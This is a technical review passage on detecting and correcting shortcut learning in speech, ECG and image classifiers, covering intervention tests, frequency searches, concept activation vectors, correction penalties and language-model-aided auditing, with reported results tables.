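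| Alteration | GMM: all data | GMM: same class in training and test | GMM: opposite classes | AASIST: all data | AASIST: same class | AASIST: opposite classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 12% | 0, 0% | 100, 98% | 3% | 1, 1% | 36, 36% |
| Noise | 24% | 0, 0% | 100, 100% | 4% | 0, 0% | 100, 100% |
| Loudness | 8% | 8, 8% | 8, 9% | 3% | 2, 1% | 8, 10% |
| Blanked pauses | 32% | 2, 1% | 82, 91% | 2% | 1, 1% | 2, 27% |
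| μ-law | 9% | 0, 0% | 79, 82% | 2% | 2, 2% | 2, 2% |

The "opposite classes" columns contain the best evidence. An error rate of 100% there means that the detectors had learned to treat noise as a sign of one class and kept doing so when the noise moved to the other. If the noise had only drowned out the speech, the detectors would have been guessing, with an error rate near 50%.

Sahidullah and colleagues also conclude that altering fake speech in training affects the neural detector more than altering real speech. In this table, the evidence for that comes mostly from blanking the pauses, which gave an error rate of 27% when done to fake speech and 2% when done to real speech. The two error rates are close for the other alterations.

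### Modelling the scores

An error rate doesn't show which class's scores moved, or whether they moved without crossing the threshold. Sahidullah and colleagues therefore fit a linear model to the detector's score for each test recording:

score = μ + d × class + β(real) × Δ(real) + β(fake) × Δ(fake) + error

The class is 1 for real speech and 0 for fake, so d measures how well the detector separates the two without relying on the alteration. Δ(real) is 0 if the researchers treated the test recording the same way as the real training recordings, and 1 if they treated it differently. Δ(fake) is defined the same way for the fake training recordings.

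Suppose the researchers add noise to real speech in both the training and test data. A real test recording then has Δ(real) = 0 and Δ(fake) = 1, and a fake one has Δ(real) = 1 and Δ(fake) = 0. The average scores of the two classes differ by d + β(fake) − β(real). Because the researchers set β(fake) to β and β(real) to −β, this gap equals d + 2β. If they instead add the noise to fake speech in the test data, the gap becomes d − 2β.

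For AASIST and noise, d is 0.50 and β is 0.60. The gap between real and fake speech scores is 1.70 when the noise stays with its class and −0.70 when it switches, so fake speech scores higher after the switch. For loudness, β is only 0.01. The model can also measure effects that barely change the error rate. For μ-law, β is 0.24 although AASIST's error rate stayed near 2% throughout, because the alteration shifted the scores but moved hardly any of them across the threshold.

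The model is only approximate. For MP3, it predicts that AASIST will score fake speech slightly higher than real speech when the classes switch, but the 36% error rate means real speech still mostly scored higher.

### From trainable shortcuts to an existing model

Most of these experiments retrain the detector, so they show which shortcuts it can learn. An auditor can test a finished detector by changing only the test data, as Sahidullah and colleagues also did. The GMM trained on unaltered speech had an error rate of 87% when they blanked the pauses in real test recordings, and 2% when they blanked them in fake ones. AASIST stayed at about 2% both times. The GMM apparently uses natural pauses to classify speech as real, although a detector that classified any unfamiliar signal as fake would produce the same pattern.

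They also looked for shortcuts without altering the recordings. They measured the share of pauses in each recording, computed how strongly that share alone suggested real or fake speech, and added the result to the linear model. This version is a mixed-effects model, with random effects that let average scores differ between speakers and between types of fake. Pauses had much larger coefficients than background noise did. But the coefficient for fake speech was negative, so fakes with a share of pauses more typical of real speech received lower scores. A simple shortcut would have the opposite effect, so this is weaker evidence than the interventions provide.

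Some cues can't be altered. For speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person, Sahidullah and colleagues considered it infeasible to change a speaker's gender or country, or the recording session, so they compared existing pairs of recordings instead. When the different-speaker pairs shared gender and country, the error rate was 0.39% if the same-speaker pairs came from one session and 2.63% if they came from different sessions. The system probably benefits from recognising the room or microphone.

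The researchers acknowledge that they needed expertise in speech to choose their changes, and that other fields would need their own experts. They also tested one change at a time, but a real recording may combine a poor microphone, echo and compression.

### Letting a language model look for the cause

In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) study weight-space programming, in which a language model edits a trained network by reading and rewriting its weights. In one of their five experiments, language models had to find a hidden shortcut before editing the network, which required them to think of the cue.

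They trained networks on PTB-XL heart recordings to recognise five broad diagnostic categories, one of which was myocardial infarction (a heart attack). They planted an artifact in 98% of the infarction recordings and 2% of the others, a much tighter link than that of the static noise in lead II, which affected half of one class. There were three versions:

- Mains hum is interference from the electricity supply.
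- A calibration pulse is a test signal at the start of the recording.
- A "muscle filter" removes detail above about 20 Hz.

They then imitated a second hospital by putting the artifact in a random half of the recordings, so that it no longer indicated an infarction. They used only networks in which the shortcut clearly reduced performance and removing the artifact from the recordings recovered less than 80% of the loss.

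Each language model received the network, practice recordings from the second hospital, and diagnoses for 500 of those recordings. It could run the network 30 times, on either practice recordings or signals it had designed itself, and it received the scores and internal activations from each run. It had to name the cause and return corrected weights without using gradient descent.

A diagnosis could earn four points, one each for identifying the cause, identifying the affected recordings, providing causal evidence, and locating the shortcut in the network. The table also shows the share of infarction calls that the artifact alone could flip.

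| Case | Points: Claude Opus 5.5 | Points: GLM-5.3 | Points: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Flipped before repair | Flipped after repair: Opus, GLM, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mains hum | 4 | 4 | 3 | 81% | 0, 1, 0% |
| Calibration pulse | 4 | 4 | 4 | 91% | 0, 0, 6% |
| Muscle filter | 4 | 4 | 2 | 75% | 2, 3, 14% |
| Control, no artifact | Correct | Partly correct | Partly correct | – | – |

Opus and GLM named all three artifacts. Opus said the muscle filter left the signal intact up to 21 Hz, halved it at 25 Hz and removed it above 29 Hz. The true values were 20, 25 and 30 Hz. DeepSeek never identified a filter, but its edit cut the share of flipped calls from 75% to 14%. A successful repair is therefore poor evidence that the language model understood the fault. In another experiment, Opus and DeepSeek repaired hidden faults in brain-recording networks almost completely, but named the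 mechanism in at most 17% of runs.

The control tested for false alarms, using a network that had no planted shortcut and did worse at the second hospital because the patients there had more severe conditions. None of the three language models falsely reported an artifact. This is encouraging, but if each had a 50% chance of a false alarm, all three would still pass one time in eight.

Opus's edits also raised the score for infarction detection at the second hospital from 0.67–0.69 to 0.84–0.86, where 0.5 is guessing. The best edit for each artifact still scored 0.007 to 0.029 below the best conventional retraining on the same 500 labelled recordings. Some of those retraining methods require already knowing the artifact, for example to add it to training recordings at random, so identifying the artifact may be more useful than the edit.

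### What the language models had to help them

The prompt narrowed the search considerably by stating that the network did worse at a second hospital, especially on infarctions, and that relying on anything in the recording that doesn't come from the heart is a defect. An auditor often doesn't know that a model is failing, let alone for which diagnosis. All three artifacts are also familiar problems in electrocardiography, so a language model could have learned about them from textbooks. PTB-XL is public, and Varam and colleagues think the language models had probably seen it in training.

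Each language model diagnosed each case only once, so we don't know how often Opus would find the muscle filter in ten attempts. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the diagnoses against criteria written beforehand. The flip rates don't depend on that grader and are the most reliable part of the result.

The experiment also does not show how much the interventions contributed. Half of the practice recordings contained the artifact, so a language model might have noticed hum by analysing them without running the network. It probably did not find the cause from the weights alone, since in a separate test no language model could work out from the weights what task a brain-recording network performed. Repeating the search for shortcuts with no runs of the network, or with five, would measure what the interventions add.

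*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) applies a similar approach to images. Its program, SAIA, proposes cues a vision model might rely on, tests them on generated and edited images, and revises its conclusions. SAIA outperformed versions without the revision step. But it uses a language model whose biases may limit the cues it proposes or lead it to confirm its first guess. Such programs still work only if the right cue is proposed, but a language model proposes it instead of a person.

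### Searching through frequencies

For some kinds of cue, an auditor can search systematically instead of guessing. An image is a sum of wave patterns with different spacings and directions. Widely spaced waves (low frequencies) form broad areas of light and dark, and closely spaced waves (high frequencies) form fine texture. A network might recognise a class from a few of these patterns and ignore the rest, which researchers call a frequency shortcut.

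Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, search for such patterns in six rounds:

1. Compute the image's frequency spectrum with a Fourier transform and divide it into large patches.
2. Keep a random 60% of the patches, set the others to zero, and convert the spectrum back into an image.
3. Measure the network's error for each class on images filtered in this way, and repeat with hundreds of other random selections.
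4. For each class, keep the selections with the lowest error and search within them using smaller patches.

After six rounds, about 5% (0.6⁶) of the frequencies remain. The final test measures how often the network still recognises the class from them.

An earlier method by the same group, described in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), removed one frequency at a time and measured how much the classifier's performance dropped, so it can overlook frequencies that matter only in combination. On ten ImageNet classes, a ResNet18 recognised airliners 88% of the time from the frequencies selected by the new search, but only 8% of the time from those selected by the old method. The new search took 220 hours for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, compared with an estimated 8,500 hours for the old method.

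The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes four networks recognised from about 5% of the frequencies. A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time.

| Network | Recognised in over 10% of images | Over 50% | Over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-b) | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| Compact transformer (CCT) | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Weak dependence of this kind is common, but very strong dependence is rare. The random search can miss strong cases, so the true counts may be higher. The most extreme class was "window screen", which the ResNet18 recognised in 66% of ordinary images and 94% of filtered ones. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the network relies mainly on these simple features.

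The filter could also explain some of that increase. Deleting most frequencies can leave a repetitive pattern, and a network might mistake any such image for a window screen. An auditor could check this by applying the same filter to other classes and counting the false positives. The 2023 study did this and found that a VGG16 limited to 1% of the frequencies labelled 76% of oxen correctly but also labelled 35% of other images as oxen. The 2025 study counts only correct recognitions.

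Also, not every frequency shortcut is a shortcut in the stricter sense of a cue irrelevant to the task. For example, a fine grid is good evidence of a window screen. The search shows that a small set of frequencies is enough for the network to classify an image, but people still have to judge whether those frequencies should be enough.

Whether relying on these frequencies does harm depends on the new data. Classes with frequency shortcuts did better than other classes on new photographs and on images with noise or blur, which mostly preserve texture. They did worse on cartoons, paintings and other artistic versions, which don't. Testing a model on new photographs could therefore make the shortcut look like an advantage.

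### Why a pixel heatmap would not show the cue

A heatmap assigns relevance to places, but a single frequency extends over the whole image or recording. Suppose hum is present in all 12,000 values of a heart recording and contributes 6 to the network's output, while one R-peak covers five values and contributes 1. If each contribution is spread evenly, each value gets a relevance of 0.0005 from the hum, and each of the five values in the peak gets 0.2 from the peak. The heatmap would highlight the peak, although the hum contributes six times as much. The muscle filter is even harder to show, because the cue is the absence of fine detail. For the window screen and the blurred backgrounds of the dog photographs, a heatmap could highlight the right region without showing which property of it the network used.

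*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) uses a hand-built network, whose workings are known exactly, to demonstrate the problem. The network separates slow waves of about 1 Hz from faster ones of about 4 Hz, using one filter that passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another that passes those above. An ordinary heatmap highlighted points at regular intervals along the signal, which explained little. Calculating relevance for frequencies instead of time steps highlighted 1 Hz for the slow wave and 4 Hz for the fast one.

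LRP can produce the same kind of heatmap. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) adds a layer in front of the network that builds the signal from its frequencies. This layer doesn't change the network's output, but it lets LRP trace relevance back from time steps to frequencies. In a simple artificial task with little noise, LRP assigned almost all of the relevance to the right frequencies.

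The auditor still has to choose which kind of heatmap to compute. A frequency heatmap suits mains hum, but a short calibration pulse spreads its energy over many frequencies, so an ordinary heatmap over time would show it better.

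## Combining methods: from a suspicious cluster to a labelled artifact

Researchers can test a cue by intervention only after they have thought of it, and a suspicious cluster can suggest one. But the cluster may miss some affected images, include unaffected ones, or reflect a medically valid feature. Reveal2Revise, which Pahde and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a procedure for getting from a first suspicion to a corrected model. They later added a loop that uses a few suspicious images to label a whole dataset.

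### From a few images to a labelled dataset

Reveal2Revise has four stages: reveal the shortcut, represent it inside the model (usually as a CAV), revise the model so that it relies on the shortcut less, and evaluate the result. The auditor repeats them until the model needs no further correction. The newer loop expands the first two stages:

1. Cluster the explanations for one class, or use PCX, and pick out images that seem to share an artifact. Label these images 1 and all others 0.
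2. Fit a CAV that separates the two groups in a chosen layer.
3. Compute the bias score of every image labelled 0. People inspect the highest-scoring ones and change the label to 1 wherever they see the artifact.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.
5. In every image labelled 1, trace the bias score back to the pixels to locate the artifact.

Refitting the CAV matters because the first cluster may not be typical. Suppose that neuron 1 responds to pacemakers and neuron 2 to monitor cables. Almost all the images labelled 0 show neither and have activations of (0, 0). The pacemaker images in the first cluster all happen to show a cable too, with activations of (4, 3). The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a CAV of (4, 3).

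An image of a pacemaker without a cable, (4, 0), then has a bias score of 16. An image with several cables and no pacemaker, (0, 6), ranks higher with a score of 18. People who inspect both images will relabel the first and leave the second unchanged. Once they have added as many cable-free pacemaker images as there were images in the cluster, the CAV becomes (4, 1.5). The pacemaker image still scores 16, but the cable image's score falls to 9.

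In this loop, people inspect only images labelled 0, so an image that entered the first cluster by mistake keeps its label of 1 and continues to distort the CAV. An auditor could fix this by also checking the lowest-scoring images labelled 1. The labelling may also be incomplete even after the labels stop changing, because images with an unusual-looking version of the artifact may rank too low for anyone to inspect.

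### The pacemaker, step by step

Pahde and colleagues' results for the VGG16 that detects enlarged hearts show how the loop could work on a natural artifact. Latent SpRAy found an outlier group of pacemaker images in the tenth convolutional layer, and these images could supply the first examples.

A CAV fitted in the same layer ranked unseen test images with an average precision of 0.87. Pahde and colleagues then checked an image at the 99th percentile of those labelled as having no pacemaker, and found one. The same check on skin images turned up an unlabelled ruler and a barely visible ink mark. Step 3 should catch these errors. The reported precision is probably a little too low, because each unlabelled pacemaker near the top of the ranking counts as a mistake.

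For the last step, Pahde and colleagues computed heatmaps and masks of the pacemaker from the CAV. They show examples but give no score, because they had no outlines of the real devices for comparison. They did not correct the network, so its reliance on pacemakers remains unconfirmed.

The steps were also less connected than the description of the loop suggests, because Pahde and colleagues fitted the CAV to existing pacemaker labels rather than to the SpRAy group. They don't report how well a CAV fitted only to that group would perform, how many rounds the loop takes, or how many images people have to open. The closest evidence comes from Delzer and Bender, who drew SpRAy clusters by hand and found that correction with the resulting labels lost about a quarter of its benefit. They did not refine those labels with a CAV, which might have recovered some of the loss.

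### How well bias scores find an artifact

Pahde and colleagues ranked the test images for each artifact by CAV and by the best single neuron in each layer. The table gives the average precision of both, with the CAV first. (Brightness, for which CAVs were nearly perfect, is left out.)

| Artifact | VGG16, layer 4 | VGG16, layer 10 | ResNet50, block 1 | ResNet50, block 3 | Vision transformer, last layer |
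|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 0.99 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.08 |
| Ruler | 0.85 / 0.31 | 0.93 / 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.24 |
| Microscope rim | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.17 | 0.86 / 0.26 | 0.83 / 0.50 |
| Timestamp | 0.85 / 0.29 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.90 / 0.79 |
| Pacemaker | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.83 / 0.20 | 0.47 / 0.15 |

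Across all nine layers they tested, the CAV was better in 41 of 45 comparisons for these five artifacts. In two of the four exceptions, the gap was large. In the last convolutional layer of the VGG16, one neuron scored 0.83 for timestamps and the CAV only 0.43. In the last block of the ResNet50, one neuron scored 0.95 for pacemakers, better than any CAV in any network. A network sometimes develops a neuron that responds almost only to one artifact, and a CAV that combines hundreds of neurons may then add more noise than information. An auditor who has some labels should therefore try single neurons too.

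The choice of layer hardly matters for band-aids but is decisive for pacemakers. If the loop stops making progress, the layer may be the cause, so it makes sense to fit CAVs in several layers and compare them on held-out labelled images.

Average precision is the right measure for this work because artifacts are rare. In the third block of the ResNet50, the best pacemaker neuron had an average precision of only 0.20, although its area under the ROC curve was 0.94. An area of 0.94 means that an image with a pacemaker outranks, on average, 94% of the images without one. If 50 images in 1,000 have a pacemaker, the remaining 6% is 57 images, so a person viewing the images from the top of the ranking could see more without a pacemaker than with one.

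Good retrieval shows that the model encodes the artifact, but not that the model uses it. In the OSCAR experiments, the face network trained on balanced data encoded gender almost as clearly as the biased one. Pahde and colleagues describe a variant of the bias score, but report no results for it, that replaces activations with latent relevances for one class, so an artifact would score highly only if it contributed to the model's output for that class.

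### Finding the artifact in the image

To locate an artifact, Pahde and colleagues explain the bias score instead of the diagnosis. They treat each neuron's contribution to the score as its relevance and use LRP to pass that relevance back to the pixels. They then apply an automatic threshold to the resulting heatmap to get a mask.

They had exact outlines for the two planted artifacts with a definite location, and measured overlap as

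overlap = pixels in both the mask and the outline ÷ pixels in either

Timestamps gave an overlap of up to 0.68 in the ResNet50 and 0.60 in the VGG16. The overlap for microscope rims never exceeded 0.16, because the networks responded only to the inner edge of the black area. If a rim covers 3,000 pixels and the mask marks 600, of which 500 are in the rim, the overlap is 500 ÷ 3,100 = 0.16, even though most of the mask lies on the rim.

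A mask of the edge may be enough to correct a model. Pahde and colleagues tested this with RRR (right for the right reasons), which retrains a network with a penalty for sensitivity to masked pixels. On skin images with added rims, VGG16 reached 73% accuracy with either automatic masks or exact outlines, compared with 25% without the penalty. Automatic masks helped ResNet50 less, raising accuracy from 28% to 43%, compared with 51% for exact outlines.

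The best layer for locating an artifact may differ from the best layer for finding affected images. For timestamps in the VGG16, ranking images by CAV worked best at layer 4, but only 18% of the relevance there fell on the timestamp. At layer 10, the ranking was worse, but 53% of the relevance fell on the timestamp.

An auditor can also use masks to cut out a natural artifact and paste it onto clean images, as in the 2023 experiments with band-aids and rulers. This produces an attacked test set for that artifact.

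### Correction as a test of the suspicion

Correcting a model can also help confirm a shortcut. If training the model to ignore a suspected direction restores its accuracy on an attacked test set, the model had probably been using that direction.

RR-ClArC does this by adding a penalty to the normal training loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × (g · h)²

Here h is the CAV, and g is the gradient, which gives the change in the model's output for a small change in each neuron's activation. Their product measures how fast the output changes as the activations move along the CAV, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the output rises by 3 for each unit moved along the CAV, the penalty is 9λ, and the network can reduce it only by becoming less sensitive to the artifact's direction.

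The comparison model had the same extra training without the penalty. These are the results for the ResNet50:

| Planted artifact | Attacked test set, no penalty | Attacked test set, RR-ClArC | Clean test set, no penalty | Clean test set, RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope rim | 28% | 76% | 87% | 86% |
| Timestamp | 62% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Brightness | 44% | 79% | 81% | 82% |

The corrected and uncorrected networks were tested on the same images, so hidden lesions or unfamiliar brightness can't explain the difference between them. Clean accuracy barely changed, so the penalty probably didn't just produce a better classifier. Some of the gain might still come from any penalty of this kind. A control that penalised an unrelated direction would test this, but Pahde and colleagues don't report one.

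A failed correction is much harder to interpret. In the vision transformer trained with microscope rims, RR-ClArC reduced the measured sensitivity to the CAV from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on the attacked test set rose only from 27% to 31%. With timestamps, accuracy stayed at 42%. The transformer clearly relied on both artifacts, so they must have affected its output in ways that the CAV did not capture. Penalising the artifact's pixels with RRR worked better, raising accuracy to 59% for rims and 54% for timestamps. An auditor who relied on RR-ClArC alone would have wrongly dismissed both suspicions.

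### When the artifact shares a direction with something useful

A CAV may include medical features as well as the artifact, and suppressing the CAV then removes both. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues found that a CAV for bright reflections in skin images also gave high scores to clean images with pale skin or white patches, features that may matter for the diagnosis.

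They studied P-ClArC, which changes activations while the model is running and needs no retraining. With h scaled to length 1 and z as the average activation of images without the artifact, it replaces the activations a with

a − h × (h · (a − z))

P-ClArC moves the activations along the CAV until their projection onto it equals the clean average. Suppose one neuron responds to reflections and another to pale skin, and the CAV is (0.8, 0.6). An image with activations of (5, 5) has a projection of 7. If the clean average is 2, P-ClArC subtracts (7 − 2) × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3) and leaves (1, 2). This removes 80% of the signal for reflections, but also 60% of the signal for pale skin.

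Bareeva and colleagues compared suppressing artifacts in every image with suppressing them only when the network predicted a class linked to the artifact, as the mole class is linked to band-aids. They tested the networks on clean images and on images that all had an added reflection.

| Network | Clean images: no suppression | Clean images: always | Clean images: linked classes only | Reflections added: no suppression | Reflections added: always | Reflections added: linked classes only |
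|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

The ResNet18 and EfficientNet results show how entanglement can mislead an auditor. Always suppressing the artifacts lowered accuracy on images with reflections, which could suggest that the networks weren't relying on reflections, but limiting the suppression to linked classes raised that accuracy. If clean accuracy falls sharply after a correction, the auditor should question the CAV before concluding that the network doesn't rely on the artifact.

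Fitting a CAV to better examples makes it more accurate. Bareeva and colleagues measured how closely their pattern-CAVs matched the direction in which activations change when a reflection is added to an image. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 for CAVs fitted to ordinary images from the dataset and 0.62 for CAVs fitted to pairs of the same image with and without a pasted reflection. An auditor who has masks of the artifact can make such pairs.

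Another approach first separates the network's features with a sparse autoencoder. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues applied one to a network's last hidden layer, then switched off the 1% of the resulting features that correlated best with the artifact. They tested the method on skin images in which band-aids appeared on half of the benign lesions but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. A ResNet50's accuracy on malignant lesions with band-aids rose from 33.5% to 74.3%, using only 50 labelled images, all benign. The method suits an audit with SpRAy, which can supply such labels from a single class.

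The gain was much smaller for AlexNet, an older network, whose accuracy rose from 38.6% to 51.6% with the same labels. With 200 labelled images from each of the four groups, conventional retraining reached 66%, compared with 59% for switching features off. Ahsan and colleagues suggest that the method works best when particular neurons clearly encode the shortcut.

### An order of work

No study has tested sample clustering, concept clustering, PCX and interventions as one sequence. The following order combines separate results for skin images, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and heart recordings.

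1. Cluster the samples of each class by latent relevance, in at least two layers. Latent SpRAy formed a recognisable group for each planted artifact on which Pahde and colleagues report trying it, and a group of samples gives the annotation loop its first examples. The auditor should open compact groups inside the main cloud as well as isolated ones, because the noisy heart recordings did not stand apart.
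2. Cluster the neurons, using the columns of the same table. This costs little extra computation and can expose an artifact that is common among the samples, as it did with the static noise.
3. Fit PCX with several different numbers of prototypes. It describes the whole class, including ordinary behaviour, and drew attention to the insertion tube when neither kind of clustering isolated it. By this point the auditor also knows which neurons to look for in the prototypes.
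4. Run the annotation loop on each suspicious group. It collects many more examples, which help people decide what the group has in common, and provides masks for the next step.
5. Add or remove the suspected artifact and measure the change in predictions. The earlier steps can flag harmless groups, and only this one directly measures reliance. It should come before any correction, because correcting a model for a cue it doesn't use can damage valid features for nothing.
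6. Correct the model, repeat the intervention, and audit the new model from the beginning. Bareeva and colleagues cite evidence that retraining can strengthen shortcuts that nobody has labelled.

Interventions are worthwhile even if the first three steps find nothing. The endoscopy transformer relied heavily on timestamps although its prototypes looked medically sound. Familiar artifacts such as timestamps, hospital tags and rulers are easy to add to a test set, so an auditor can test them without first finding a suspicious cluster.

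### What the combination costs

Experts have to do much of the work. Applying three methods to two layers produces 48 maps and prototype tables for the eight classes of skin lesion, and 138 for the 23 heart conditions. Each may contain several groups to inspect, and the annotation loop adds more images for every group that looks suspicious.

Using several methods also produces more false alarms. Suppose each of the three methods has a 10% chance of flagging something harmless in a class, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.9³ = 27% for one class and 92% across eight classes. The 10% rate is invented, since nobody has measured the real rates.

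An auditor could instead investigate only what two methods flag, which would cut the false alarms in this example to 2.8% per class. Pahde and colleagues report results from all three methods for seven combinations of model and known artifact, excluding the natural skin artifacts. If we count only isolated groups of samples, outlier neurons and clear prototypes as detections, two methods agree in six of the seven cases. The rule would miss the insertion tube, which only PCX revealed. The rule might do worse in practice, because the people who read these maps knew what to look for.

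The 2.8% is also too low, because the three methods start from the same relevance scores and can make the same errors. If all their errors coincided, requiring two methods to agree would leave the false-alarm rate at 10%.

More independent evidence must come from other checks. DORA uses activations instead of relevances, so it can show whether a group of unusual neurons depends on LRP. The auditor can also repeat the clustering with another relevance method or a second network trained from different starting weights. Interventions avoid the problem altogether because they need only the model's outputs.

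### Letting other models do the inspecting

Looking through neurons and heatmaps is slow, so some researchers have tried using other AI models to do it. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, made a network's neurons searchable by text. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the image patches that activate it most. A model such as CLIP, which places images and text in a common space, converts each patch into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the neuron.

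An auditor can then type "watermark" and get the neurons that match it best. For a full audit, the auditor writes one list of valid concepts for a class and another of spurious ones. SemanticLens compares each neuron with both lists:

alignment = highest value of (similarity to a listed concept − similarity to an empty text)

A neuron with a similarity of 0.30 to "palm tree" and 0.22 to the empty text has a spurious alignment of 0.08. Any value above zero counts as a match. Neurons that match neither list are "unexpected" and need manual inspection. SemanticLens also computes how relevant each neuron is to the class, so the auditor can start with the most relevant ones.

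This search doesn't require a neuron to be an outlier, so it could find an artifact that many neurons represent. But somebody must still think of the right word or look through the unexpected neurons. For the class "ox" in an ImageNet network, the neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people (such as farmers ploughing with oxen) first turned up among the unexpected ones, and people identified them by hand. The paper's claim that SemanticLens works without human input therefore applies more to sorting neurons than to discovering artifacts.

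After the search, the researchers varied the cues in generated images. The network's "ox" score easily separated pictures of real oxen from pictures containing only one of the cues, a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person (above 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing). When one picture combined all three, the separation fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time. Testing one cue at a time would have underestimated how much the cues mislead the network.

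SemanticLens depends on what the patches show and what CLIP can recognise. It would probably fail on the brightness neurons in the chest X-ray model, because people couldn't see the brightness in those neurons' top images either. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may also match no concept well, as Dreyer and colleagues report for a VGG16.

In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues instead automated the reading of heatmaps. Their method divides the positive relevance in a heatmap into several regions with a Gaussian mixture model. A vision-language model receives the image, the regions and an expert's short description of the class, and writes an assessment of each region. A second prompt turns each assessment into a yes-or-no verdict, and the rejected regions become masks for retraining with RRR.

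They tested this on knee X-rays with hospital tags, which appeared on 50% of the healthy knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones.

| Vision-language model | Flagged regions that contained part of a tag | Gain in accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

The first measure covers only the regions the model flagged, so GPT-5 may have missed some tags despite scoring 100%. In a separate study, 18 people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical images agreed with GPT-4o's choice of regions in 88% of cases.

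GPT-4o rejected only the region with the tag in the knee images, but in the skin lesion images it rejected every region outside the lesion, whether or not there was a band-aid. Rejecting all those regions is useful for retraining but doesn't show an auditor which artifact the network had learned. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that experts may struggle to describe what they know, and that valid and spurious features don't always occupy separate regions. A change in brightness over the whole X-ray, for example, would leave no separate region to reject.
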